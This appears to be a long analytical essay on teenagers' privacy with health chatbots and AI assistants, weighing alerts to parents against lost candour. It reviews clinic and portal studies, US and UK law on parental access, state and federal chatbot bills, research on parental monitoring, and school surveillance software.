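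These girls had already chosen a clinic that kept their visits private, so they probably cared about privacy more than most. They were also predicting what they would do, and MacLean, summarising a 2005 survey by Jones and colleagues for the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research group, notes that actual behaviour may not match reported intentions. Most teenagers in that survey expected to keep using the clinic for contraception even if their parents had to be involved, but this was the majority answer only among those whose parents already knew they were there. Mandatory reports would thus mostly deter teenagers whose parents don't know about their visits.

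Studies of patient portals, the websites where people read their medical records and write to their doctors, measure behaviour more directly. Many US hospitals give a teenager one account and her parents a separate "proxy" account that shows less. In *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*, Ip, Yang and colleagues (2021) checked whether parents were using the teenagers' accounts. They used a program to search 25,642 messages from 3,429 teenagers' accounts at three children's hospitals for signs that an adult had written them, such as "my daughter" or a guardian's signature. After correcting for the program's errors, they estimated that guardians had used 64%, 70% and 76% of the accounts at the three hospitals.

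Some teenagers may have shared their passwords willingly, and some parents may not have known they were in the wrong account. At each hospital, at most a tenth of the teenagers' accounts had a registered proxy account beside them. At two of the hospitals, accounts with signs of a guardian were much less likely to contain a teenager's message about a sensitive subject. The odds were about a twentieth as high as in other accounts at one hospital and about a quarter as high at the other. Teenagers may hold back when a parent can read along, but the same difference would appear if parents wrote most of the messages in those accounts. Ip and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

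Parents may use access to a teenager's health records less when the teenager has to agree to it. *Views, Use, and Experiences of Web-Based Access to Pediatric Electronic Health Records*, a review, describes a portal with no restrictions where parents and guardians made 83.2% of the log-ins for adolescent patients. Another portal required older adolescents to agree before a parent could have unrestricted access, and nobody applied for it.

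Routine administration also exposes adolescents' secrets. Appointment reminders often go to whoever pays the bill, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Confidentiality Roadmap for Providers Serving Youth* (2026). The department advises clinics to ask adolescents for a safe number and to label a visit "office visit" instead of "contraception". In *Engaging Adolescents in Using Online Patient Portals*, staff at some health systems said that clinicians' inability to guarantee confidentiality had a "chilling effect" on offering portals to teenagers. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) has asked record-software companies, insurers and policymakers to help fix these problems. A doctor's promise of confidentiality now depends partly on software she did not choose, much as a chatbot's would depend on its provider's alert system.

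For *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) showed 16 adolescents aged 13 to 17 pictures and descriptions of imaginary AI products. One was ScribeBot, which transcribes and summarises a doctor's visit. Most participants liked it, but some worried about what might reach their parents. One feared that ScribeBot would write down a remark about mental health and that the doctor would then pass it on. The researchers do not say how many shared this fear. Most participants were girls of 16 or 17 from summer programmes about careers in healthcare.

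The same teenagers were mostly enthusiastic about a health tracker that would alert their *doctor* if it predicted a serious problem. Their worry about ScribeBot was partly about the recipient, one of Nissenbaum's five parameters. An AI company that wants to act on signs of danger could take this as a reason to let teenagers name a clinician or another adult to be alerted first.

### A candour calculation

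None of these studies measures how many teenagers would stop confiding in a chatbot that alerts parents, but an invented example can show which numbers matter. In this example, 1,000 teenagers in crisis have access to an assistant. If it reports nothing, 500 confide in it. If they know that it reports, 300 confide, and the system flags 80% of those.

| Of 1,000 teenagers in crisis (illustrative) | No reports | Known reports |
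|---|---|---|
| Confide in the assistant | 500 | 300 |
| Parents learn through an alert | 0 | 240 |
| Confide without setting off an alert | 500 | 60 |
| Say nothing to the assistant | 500 | 700 |

Reporting informs 240 parents, but it also leads 200 teenagers to say nothing. A company that counted only its alerts would record 240 successes and have no data on those 200 teenagers.

Let *c* be the average benefit of a conversation to a teenager, and *p* the average further benefit of alerting a parent. Reporting does more good than harm if 240*p* is greater than 200*c*, which means an alert must add more than five-sixths as much benefit as the conversation itself.

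That average includes parents who make things worse. Suppose an alert to a helpful parent does twice as much good as a conversation, and an alert to a harmful parent does three times as much harm as a conversation does good. Then more than 184 of the 240 parents (about 77%) must be helpful for reporting to be the better policy.

The result depends heavily on how many teenagers stop confiding. In the experiment by Ford and colleagues, willingness to return was about a seventh lower with the conditional promise than with complete secrecy. At that rate, about 430 teenagers would confide, 344 parents would get alerts and 70 conversations would be lost. To make up for the lost conversations, each alert would need to be worth only a fifth of a conversation. If half the teenagers stopped confiding, like the girls in Wisconsin who would have left their clinics, the system would send 200 alerts and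 lose 250 conversations, so each alert would need to be worth 1.25 conversations. The estimate of a seventh may be too optimistic for teenagers in crisis, because the exceptions to secrecy are about them.

Parents can also learn without an alert. Suppose the assistant encourages teenagers to talk to a parent, as a good doctor would, and 30% of those who confide without triggering an alert do so. Without reports, 150 parents learn from their children. With reports, 240 learn from alerts and 18 from their children, for a total of 258. Reporting then informs only 108 more parents but still loses the same 200 conversations, so it is worthwhile only if informing a parent is worth more than about 1.85 conversations. A product that reports should therefore have to do better than one that only helps teenagers tell a parent themselves.

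The case for reporting would be stronger if fewer teenagers fell silent, more parents helped, or the conversations were worth less. The third condition is especially relevant to chatbots. If the assistant gives a suicidal teenager poor advice, or keeps her from talking to anyone else, losing the conversation may do her no harm and could even help her. The loss is also smaller if teenagers who avoid the assistant talk to a friend or a doctor instead. The example leaves out false alarms about teenagers who are not in crisis, which would weigh against reporting.

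### The claim of parents

Many parents would reject this calculation because a parent's knowledge counts in it only when it helps the child. The father is responsible for his daughter. He will drive her to hospital, pay for her treatment and live with the consequences. He has known her for 15 years, while her doctor may see her for half an hour a year. If somebody else decides not to tell him that she has stopped eating, he can't fulfil his legal and moral duties to her. On this view, he doesn't need to prove that reports improve outcomes, just as he doesn't need to prove that he is a better parent than a stranger.

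This view has considerable support in American law. In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), a case about parents who placed their children in state mental hospitals, the Supreme Court presumed that parents generally act in their children's best interests and have judgment that children lack. *Guiding Principles for Adolescent Web-Based Portal Access Policies* notes that US public opinion also supports parents' access to adolescents' records, and that most adolescents rely on their parents to help manage their care.

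Ip and colleagues cite a national survey of 1,000 parents in which most favoured access to adolescents' records, even though they believed it would make adolescents withhold information from doctors.

The objection is right that the father's interest involves more than how many alerts he receives. That interest is a reason to give him a say in whether his daughter uses an assistant and what rules it follows, and to tell him about serious danger. It is a weaker reason to let him read everything, because she may then confide nothing. Some parents are themselves the danger, which is why the HIPAA rule lets clinics refuse access to a child's records to parents they reasonably suspect of abuse.

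Parental authority and confidentiality also conflict less than the dispute suggests. Under HIPAA, a father can use his authority to let his daughter talk privately with her doctor, much as he does when he accepts alerts without transcripts. The disagreement is harder to resolve when a daughter wants privacy and her father refuses it.

### Where the doctor is a poor model for a chatbot

A doctor who doesn't tell a father that his daughter is skipping lunch can keep treating the girl. The doctor can weigh her again next month, refer her to a specialist, and decide later to tell the father. If a chatbot keeps the same secret, there may be no responsible adult who knows. The medical case for confidentiality depends on secrecy bringing the patient to someone who can treat her, and an ordinary chatbot can't treat her. This difference is a reason for the chatbot to alert someone, though not necessarily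 a parent.

The doctor can also judge whether the girl understands her situation, as both Gillick competence and justified paternalism require. The doctor has met the girl, often more than once, and can ask questions until satisfied. A chatbot may not know its user's age, let alone whether she is eating dinner. It could apply a rule about danger, but it would have weak grounds for deciding that one 15-year-old is mature enough for confidentiality and another is not.

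The laws that support a clinician's promise of confidentiality to a teenager also mostly don't cover AI assistants. HIPAA covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle records for them. It would normally apply to a hospital's chatbot but not to a general-purpose chatbot that a teenager uses at home, even if the conversation is about medical matters. State laws on minors' consent deal with treatment, and a chat about skipping lunch is probably not treatment. Children's data protection law applies to more of these products, but it was written more to regulate how companies use data than to keep a child's secrets from a parent.

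Finally, doctors have to send the parent out of the room to create privacy, while a teenager with a phone usually has it already. She may talk to a chatbot every night, about far more than her health, so a transcript would reveal much more than the notes of a yearly visit. She may also assume that nobody else will find out. One participant in the study by Lee and colleagues imagined that young people with an addiction could have therapy sessions with an AI "without having to worry about someone else knowing". A doctor corrects that assumption at the start of the visit, but a chatbot user gets no such correction unless the company builds one in.

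## A child's privacy and a parent's right to know, in law

Suppose the father of the girl who skips lunch asks OpenAI for everything she has typed since the summer. Whether the company must send it depends on her age, where the family lives and who supplied the chatbot.

People arguing about such requests often confuse three legal ideas. *Parental consent* determines whether a company may collect a child's data. *Parental access* lets a parent see what the company has collected. A *privacy right against the parent* would let the child keep something from the parent. A father who signs a school trip form allows his daughter to go, but the form doesn't entitle him to read the diary she keeps on the trip. Even if another rule did, she might still have a right to object.

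### COPPA and children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) covers websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and other services whose operators actually know a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the rule that implements the act. The rule's definition of consent, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a company to make a reasonable effort to ensure that a parent receives notice of its practices and authorises them before it collects a child's personal information.

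The eCFR's *Right of parent to review personal information provided by a child* lets a parent ask what types of information a company has collected from their child, review that information, and order the company to delete it and collect no more. The company must check that the person asking is the child's parent. Information about a child counts as personal when the company combines it with an identifier such as an account name, so messages in a logged-in chat should qualify. The right covers information "collected from the child", so it may cover the child's messages but not the chatbot's replies.

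The section makes no exception for a child who objects and doesn't require the company to tell her about the disclosure. "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", it protects a company from liability if it discloses in good faith after following reasonable procedures. It would not protect a company that withheld messages because they described a violent father. However, a US clinic that reasonably suspected the father of abuse could refuse him his daughter's records.

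The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs separate consent before it discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC explained that training AI systems is not integral. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, which matters for chatbots that children talk to aloud. Companies must also publish a retention policy and may keep a child's data only for as long as they reasonably need it. This also limits parents, who can't review messages the company has already deleted. The amendments left the age limit at 13 and did not give children any say over what their parents see.

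### From 13 to 17

When a child turns 13, her parent loses the power under COPPA to consent to the collection of her data and the right to review it. No general federal privacy law replaces these rights. A 15-year-old's father has no federal right to see her ChatGPT messages, and she has no clear federal right to stop OpenAI from showing them to him. The company mostly decides what parents can see, so OpenAI can offer them alerts without transcripts while Khan Academy offers them transcripts.

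Some states fill part of this gap. California's general privacy act gives people a right to obtain the data a company holds about them, and it lets parents request that data on behalf of a minor child, which would include a 15-year-old. Virginia's act lets parents make such requests only for children under 13.

US courts have also given children little privacy from parents who monitor them directly rather than through a company. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a federal appeals court considered the case of a mother who had recorded her 14-year-old daughter's phone calls. It held that a parent can consent to a recording on the child's behalf if the parent believes, in good faith and on objectively reasonable grounds, that the recording is necessary for the child's welfare. The child does not have to agree to the recording or know about it.

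### School records

If a school supplies the chatbot, a parent's right to see records doesn't depend on whether the child is under 13. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) covers schools that receive money from the US Department of Education. It lets parents inspect their child's education records and gives the school up to 45 days to comply with a request. The right passes to the student when she turns 18 or goes to college.

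An education record is one that directly relates to a student and that the school, or a party acting for it, maintains. If a software company stores a log of a pupil's conversations for the school, that log would usually qualify. A log that disappears within hours might not, because the Supreme Court suggested in *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002) that "maintaining" a record means keeping it in something like a filing cabinet or a permanent database. So the father could have a right to read what his daughter typed to the school's tutor but not what she told ChatGPT outside school.

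FERPA exempts notes that a staff member makes as a private memory aid and shows to nobody except a temporary substitute. A school counsellor can therefore write a page about the girl's eating that her father has no right to see. A chatbot's log would not normally qualify, because it is stored on a server where the school or its supplier can read it. In this respect the girl has more legal privacy with the counsellor than with the chatbot, though few 15-year-olds are likely to know that. FERPA does not require the school to volunteer anything to parents or to tell a pupil that a parent has asked.

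### Consent and access in Britain

Britain uses the same age for consent as COPPA but treats access very differently. After leaving the European Union, Britain kept its own version of the EU's data law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For online services offered directly to children, Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age at which a child can consent to the use of her data at 16 and lets countries lower it to 13. Britain chose 13, France chose 15 and Germany kept 16. Below that age, someone with parental responsibility must consent.

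Article 8 requires a parent's permission only if a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data. A company can sometimes rely on another ground, such as its own legitimate interests. Britain also exempts preventive and counselling services, so that a child can contact a helpline without permission from a parent, who may be the reason for the call. A chatbot built for counselling might qualify, but a general-purpose one that a girl sometimes tells about her moods probably would not.

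The right to see the data belongs to the child, even if she is very young, and a parent who asks for the data is exercising that right on the child's behalf. If the child can understand what the right means, the company should normally answer her and not her parent, unless she has authorised the parent to act or answering the parent is evidently in her best interests. Scottish law presumes that a child of 12 has enough understanding. The rest of the UK has no fixed age, and the company has to consider the child's maturity, what the data reveals, any duty of confidence to her, and what might happen if her parent sees it.

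### The Children's Code and the UN Convention

Britain also regulates the tools that let parents monitor their children. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, issued the Children's Code, a statutory code for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Courts must take the code into account where it is relevant. Its *Parental controls* standard requires a service that lets a parent monitor a child's online activity to give the child an obvious sign while this is happening, such as a lit-up icon.

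The explanation should suit the child's age. For children up to five, the ICO suggests audio or video explaining that a parent is told what they do online, to keep them safe. From 13, the material should explain the balance between the parent's rights and the child's. Parents should also learn about the child's right to privacy. The ICO's *Recommended actions in the Children's code* suggests explaining to parents why children have a right to know when someone is tracking their online activity. A separate ICO checklist, also titled *Parental controls*, warns that a service risks breaching both data protection law and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child if children don't know about the controls.

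When the ICO announced the code, Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, welcomed this standard. He told The National (*UK children to get right to know if parents are spying*) that worried parents could easily go too far. The standard does not stop them. If a British company has a lawful and fair basis for sharing a 15-year-old's chats, it can offer her parents full transcripts and meet the standard by telling her.

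An icon works well for live location tracking, but less well for alerts or requests for old messages. With alerts, software may scan every message but report almost none of them to the parent, so a permanently lit icon could make the girl think her father is reading along. If he asks in March for messages she typed in January, no icon could have warned her at the time. In both cases she would need a sentence of explanation.

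The privacy right that the ICO has in mind comes from the Convention, which the UN adopted in 1989. Article 16 protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and correspondence. Article 5 tells states to respect parents' right to guide their children in a way that fits the children's evolving capacities. Neither article settles whether a parent may read a child's chat log, but in 2021 the UN committee that monitors the Convention gave more specific guidance in General Comment 25, which covers the digital environment. The committee advised that parents' monitoring should be proportionate and take account of the child's growing capacities. It warned that careless monitoring may keep a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive. It also opposed digital surveillance of children that is routine, indiscriminate or done without their knowledge.

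The Convention binds governments and gives a child no direct claim against her father or OpenAI. Britain ratified it in 1991. The United States signed it but is the only UN member state that has not ratified it, so an American 15-year-old can't rely on it in court.

### State chatbot laws

The rules above apply to all kinds of data. Since 2025, American legislators have also written laws specifically for chatbots, some of which cover what a company must tell parents.

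| Law or bill | What the company must report or show | To whom | Must it tell the child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Yearly totals of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | A state suicide prevention office | No; the totals identify nobody |
| California's Adam's Law, from July 2027: imminent danger | A credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, unless the company offers a direct link to a crisis line instead | A parent with a linked account | Yes |
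| California's Adam's Law, from July 2027: after harm | A death or serious self-harm that the company knows resulted from the conversations | A parent, if practicable | No express duty |
| New York's S. 9051-B, from January 2027 | Nothing | Nobody | Does not arise |
| Federal CHATBOT Act, as introduced | A teenager's attempt to open an account; in a family account, all conversations and attempts to get round the controls | A parent | No express duty |

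SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which it defines partly by whether a system can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It therefore probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. It must also refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These disclosures, reminders and referrals go to the user, not to a parent.

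Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces the provisions for known minors. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), does not delay the repeal, but most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. For the first six months of 2027, California will apparently have neither the old nor the new special rules for minors, although the crisis referral for all users continues.

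From July 2027, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify the parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child an easy way to connect directly with a crisis line, or do both. It can notify the parent only if this does not risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child that it is doing so. A company can therefore comply without alerting a parent before harm occurs. Children with linked accounts must also be told in advance that a parent may hear about signs of risk to their safety or well-being. That warning covers much more than imminent self-harm, and a child who reads it may reasonably expect a parent to hear about skipped lunches, for example.

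After a death or serious self-harm, the company must notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so. This duty has no exception for a parent who might harm the child. The company must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, and it can't delete the child's account during that time. Adam's Law expressly leaves parents free to request a child's data under the state's general privacy act, so a parent may still be able to get the conversations the child most wants to erase.

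Adam's Law also gives children a reason to link their accounts to a parent's. By default, a child may use a company's companion chatbots for only two hours a day, with no push notifications and no memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A 15-year-old who wants a third hour must therefore ask her father to link accounts. The link also makes it possible for him to receive alerts, but the law does not require companies to show him her conversations.

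New York took a different approach by barring companies from offering minors a dozen kinds of "unsafe" chatbot features, under a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) contains no duty to notify parents, but it bans output that encourages a child to keep her conversations with the chatbot secret, or not to seek help from professionals or appropriate adults. California will similarly require reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to hide their use.

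These bans protect children from a chatbot that draws them away from their families, but they could also make it awkward for a chatbot to offer confidentiality. A doctor may tell a girl that their talk will stay private. If a chatbot told her the same thing, a prosecutor might say it was encouraging her to keep a secret. Telling her accurately who can read the chat would be safer than promising privacy, and suggesting that she talk to an adult would be safer still. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, as saying that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined.

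Another New York provision could affect alerts to parents. It bans features that use what a child has said about her health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. It is probably aimed at chatbots that use what a child has confided to seem like a friend. Read literally, it might also cover software that warns a parent when a child's conversations over three weeks show that she has been skipping lunch.

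Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws so far in 2026 when MultiState compiled *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). All of these laws require reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and crisis protocols that direct users to outside help are also common. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). State rules on parents vary more. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) tracks parental consent and parental tools as a separate category, alongside rules such as those on age checks and advertising.

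### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced with two colleagues in April of that year, would give parents more rights than any other federal bill. A company that knows a user is under 13 would have to require a family account. For a user aged 13 to 17, it would have to notify a parent of the attempt to sign up, obtain the parent's consent, and offer the parent an optional family account.

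A family account would give the parent a full record of the child's conversations and tools to "monitor, analyze, and understand" them at scale. The parent could also receive alerts when the child tries to get round the controls. The bill's rules on family accounts require clear information for parents but don't expressly require a company to tell the child that someone can read her chats. An American company could therefore comply with the bill while hiding this from a 12-year-old, although the British code says she should see it.

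The bill would close much of the gap after 13 by extending parental consent to 17, and it would give parents with family accounts access to their children's transcripts. A father who consented to an ordinary account for his daughter would get no transcripts. If he opened a family account to set time limits, he would get the transcripts too, and the bill does not require companies to let him give up that access. He could promise not to look, but his daughter would have no way to check. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that the bill imposes a single way of raising children.

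The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to its announcement, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Modern Action, a website that helps people contact their representatives, reports that the committee approved a substitute text, so details may differ from the version described here. The House had passed its own package on children's online safety by late June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called the House package "toothless". In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass online safety measures in the annual defence bill, Mollenkamp (2026) writes in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

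### One father, two children, two countries

Suppose the father also has a 12-year-old son, who has told a chatbot that he is being bullied. The father asks for full transcripts of both children's chats.

If the family lives in the United States and the son uses a chatbot made for children, COPPA entitles the father to the boy's messages once he proves he is the parent. Nobody has to tell the boy. If the son signed up for ChatGPT with a false age, OpenAI learns from the father's letter that the boy is 12, and COPPA then applies. ChatGPT's terms bar children under 13, so OpenAI would probably close the account and delete the data. The father would do well to ask for the messages before he mentions deletion.

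In most states, OpenAI could refuse the father's request for the 15-year-old's log. In California, he could make a request on her behalf under the general privacy act, though it is arguable whether a request she opposes is made on her behalf. If her school provided the chatbot, FERPA would probably entitle him to the log anywhere in the country. The CHATBOT Act would give him access to both children's future conversations if both had family accounts.

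In Britain, a company that relies on consent to use the son's data needs the father's consent, but giving it doesn't entitle him to the transcript. In Scotland, the company should presume that the boy, who is 12, can exercise his own right of access. In England, it has to judge, without having met him, whether he understands what he would be handing over. If he doesn't, the father can normally act for him, unless disclosure would be against the boy's interests. The daughter almost certainly does understand, so the company should normally send her messages to her father only if she agrees.

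A company that deals with its users only online can't easily assess their maturity, so the simplest course is to ask the child. The child then also learns of the request, which no American rule guarantees. In either country, a father who doesn't want to ask his daughter or the company can try to read the messages on her phone, or install software that copies them to his own.

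## Surveillance and voluntary disclosure: what monitoring software achieves

A father can learn that his daughter skips lunch by monitoring her, or she can tell him. Monitoring includes looking through her phone, installing software that copies her messages and asking her school what she eats. Psychologists call telling him *disclosure*. She decides whether to do it and how much to say, even when he asks.

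A chatbot's alert is harder to classify. The girl disclosed something to the chatbot, but her father hears about it without her deciding to tell him, so for him the alert is a form of watching. Parents and schools watched children long before chatbots existed, and researchers have studied the results for decades.

### How parents come to know things

Many psychologists used to believe that parental monitoring kept teenagers out of trouble. They defined monitoring as keeping track of where a child goes and what she does. But most studies measured it by asking how much parents "REALLY know" about their children's activities, as Tilton-Weaver and Marshall explain in *A Historical Overview of the Field*. A mother whose son tells her everything scores high on that question even if she has never checked on him.

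In 2000 Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr published a study of Swedish 14-year-olds that separately measured three possible sources of what parents knew about their children: how often parents asked questions, how strictly children needed permission to go out, and how much children told their parents. Parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children told them, and children who told more were less often delinquent. Questions and rules mattered much less. Early studies in the United States, Chile and the Philippines also found that parents who tried to monitor their children did not always learn much.

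The study is good evidence that the information came through the child, but weaker evidence that the child gave it freely, although people often describe it as a finding about voluntary disclosure. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall object that only one item on the disclosure scale measured the child's willingness to tell. A boy who reports on his evening because his parents would otherwise keep him at home also counts as disclosing.

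### Following families over several years

A single survey can't show whether talking to parents keeps teenagers out of trouble or whether getting into trouble stops them from talking. Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, analysed three yearly questionnaires from 1,515 Swedish adolescents, starting when they were about 13. They compared each family with its own average, looking at when it talked more or less than usual. This removes the influence of any family trait that stays the same.

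When adolescents told their parents more than usual, they were less delinquent than usual the following year, by about 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra disclosure. Stricter rules were also followed by a fall in delinquency, but of only about 0.06 standard deviations. Extra questions from parents made no difference to delinquency, though adolescents whose parents asked more disclosed more a year later. Delinquency also influenced disclosure, as adolescents who became more delinquent then told their parents less.

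These results are still correlations. A new group of friends could make a boy both more secretive and more delinquent, and the method would not detect that cause. The adolescents reported everything themselves, and a third of them had left the study by the last questionnaire. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that an earlier Dutch study, with a fifth as many participants, found no such effects from one year to the next. The benefit of asking is also uncertain. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, which covered several countries, found that parents who asked more had children who disclosed more at the time, but asking did not predict later disclosure once the researchers accounted for other parenting practices.

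Some earlier studies even found that more questions preceded more delinquency. Questions might provoke teenagers, but worried parents also ask more, and they may be right to worry. If parents give up on difficult teenagers, however, monitoring will look more protective than it is. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a Dutch study in which parents relaxed their control as their children aged from 13 to 16, while delinquency rose and disclosure fell.

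### The case for active monitoring

Researchers who defend monitoring argue that a weak average effect can hide a real benefit for some teenagers. A 2010 study by Robert Laird and colleagues found that mothers' questions were associated with a fall in delinquency among young American adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised, or who doubted that their parents had a right to set rules. *A Longitudinal Study on the Effects of Parental Monitoring* found that parents' questions seemed to reduce antisocial behaviour in adolescents with low empathy and increase it in those with high empathy.

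Parental rules have better support than parental questions. In *Assessing elements of a family approach to reduce adolescent drinking frequency*, a standard deviation more parental control was associated with 16% lower odds of frequent drinking the next year. The same increase in disclosure was associated with 13% lower odds, and asking made no difference. But rules may also do harm. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report a Swedish study in which rules predicted less norm-breaking but also lower self-esteem. More restrictive monitoring made adolescents feel overcontrolled, which predicted more norm-breaking and more depressive symptoms.

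Children also hide things, so parents can't always rely on disclosure. Some parents of depressed teenagers interviewed for *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression* had looked through their child's phone or social media and learned about risky behaviour or feelings that the child had not mentioned.

The parents Stattin and Kerr studied depended on their children to answer questions, whereas an app that copies every message needs no cooperation. A father with such an app could know a great deal about a daughter who tells him nothing, but this might not do as much good as her telling him. If disclosure helps because the girl gets advice from someone she has chosen to trust, copying her messages doesn't provide that benefit. The research on parental rules also looked at open ones, such as needing permission to stay out late, which are quite unlike a hidden program. Most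 of this research is about delinquency, so it offers little evidence on whether monitoring prevents suicide.

### Apps on a child's phone

The apps that parents can buy mostly offer parental control. Pamela Wisniewski and colleagues examined 75 Android apps for teenagers' online safety in 2017 and found that 89% of the features helped parents monitor, restrict or talk to their children. The other 11% helped teenagers monitor their own behaviour, control their impulses or cope with a risk.

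In *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues searched 29,272 Google Play reviews of these apps and found 736 written by children aged 8 to 19. Of those, 76% gave the app one star. The children's average rating was 1.8 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the other reviews, which presumably came from parents. One child wrote that they and their father had "grown farther apart" since the app was installed.

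Online reviewers tend to love or hate a product, so these figures don't show what most monitored children think. They also partly reflect how children felt about limits on their devices, rather than about monitoring. Among the low ratings, 23% complained about privacy, while 35% complained that the app was too restrictive, including one from a 15-year-old whose phone worked for only an hour a day. Children who liked the apps often said that the limits helped them put the phone down. One was glad of the app because there would have been no tablet without it. That child gained some freedom by accepting supervision, and many parents would defend the apps on those grounds.

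A second study, *A matter of control or safety?* (2018), by Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, surveyed 215 parents and their teenagers aged 13 to 17 to see who uses monitoring apps. Parents who allowed their teenagers little autonomy were the most likely to use them. Teenagers who had already come to harm online were also more likely to have one on their phones. A simple comparison would therefore find more online harm among monitored teenagers even if the apps protected them, so it would not show that the apps are harmful.

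Some monitoring apps create risks of their own. Maier, Tanczer and Klausner (2025), in *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, tested 20 apps from Google's store and 20 *sideloaded* ones, which parents download from a company's website. Seventeen of the sideloaded apps disguised their names on the child's phone, often with a generic name like "System Service". None of the store apps did, because Google forbids it. Seventeen sideloaded apps also told parents to switch off Google's scanner for harmful software.

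Eight of the sideloaded apps matched known signs of stalkerware, which is software for secretly spying on someone, such as a partner. Twelve advertised that they could monitor dating apps like Tinder, whose users must be adults. Half had no privacy policy that covered the app itself, and three sent sensitive data without encryption. In May 2024, a breach at mSpy, one of the companies in the audit, exposed almost 2.4 million email addresses. A parent who installs such an app to protect a child may expose the child's messages to strangers.

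The store apps were better, but they contained more than twice as many trackers (which collect data for analytics or advertising) as the sideloaded ones. Maier and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Android parental control apps in which 72% shared data with third parties without saying so in their privacy policies.

A teenager who doesn't know about a monitoring app has no reason to fall silent, but secrecy is likely to last only while her father does nothing with what he reads. Once he asks about something she typed, she may wonder how he knows, and if she finds the app, she has a reason to doubt him about other things too. Covert monitoring is therefore most useful to a parent who wants to know but doesn't intend to help, or who needs to act only once.

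### How schools monitor pupils

American schools run the largest programmes of this kind. Roughly 1,500 school districts use software from the company Gaggle to monitor the online activity of about six million pupils, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. More than 7,000 schools or districts used products from a competitor, GoGuardian, in 2021. The RAND commentary *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) describes how such programs run in the background on school devices and accounts and flag activity that may point to self-harm.

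Gaggle's algorithm scans what pupils write and search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. If it detects possible signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers. They alert the school if they think the matter may be serious, and phone if the danger seems imminent. If nobody at the school answers, the reviewers in rare cases may ask the police to check on the pupil.

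Other companies provide fewer checks. For *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) studied the websites of 14 companies and found that 12 advertised round-the-clock monitoring. Ten used AI to flag activity, but only six mentioned a human team that reviewed the flags. The companies may do more or less than they advertise. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* adds that 29% of the companies give pupils risk scores.

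### Alerts, false alarms and what happens next

Companies rarely publish their rates of false alarms, so most of the figures come from schools' own records.

| School district | Period | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils, a tenth of the district |
| Lawrence, Kansas | Ten months | More than 1,200 alerts, of which officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
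| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 alerts to the school safety programme, leading to 72 involuntary hospitalisations |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Almost 1,000 alerts, including 281 about suicide |

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that more than 200 of the false alarms in Lawrence came from homework. The software also deleted a whole photography class's photographs after wrongly detecting nudity in them. In Vancouver it flagged an essay about the importance of consent. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, describes records from other schools in which software flagged the Book of Genesis and *Romeo and Juliet*.

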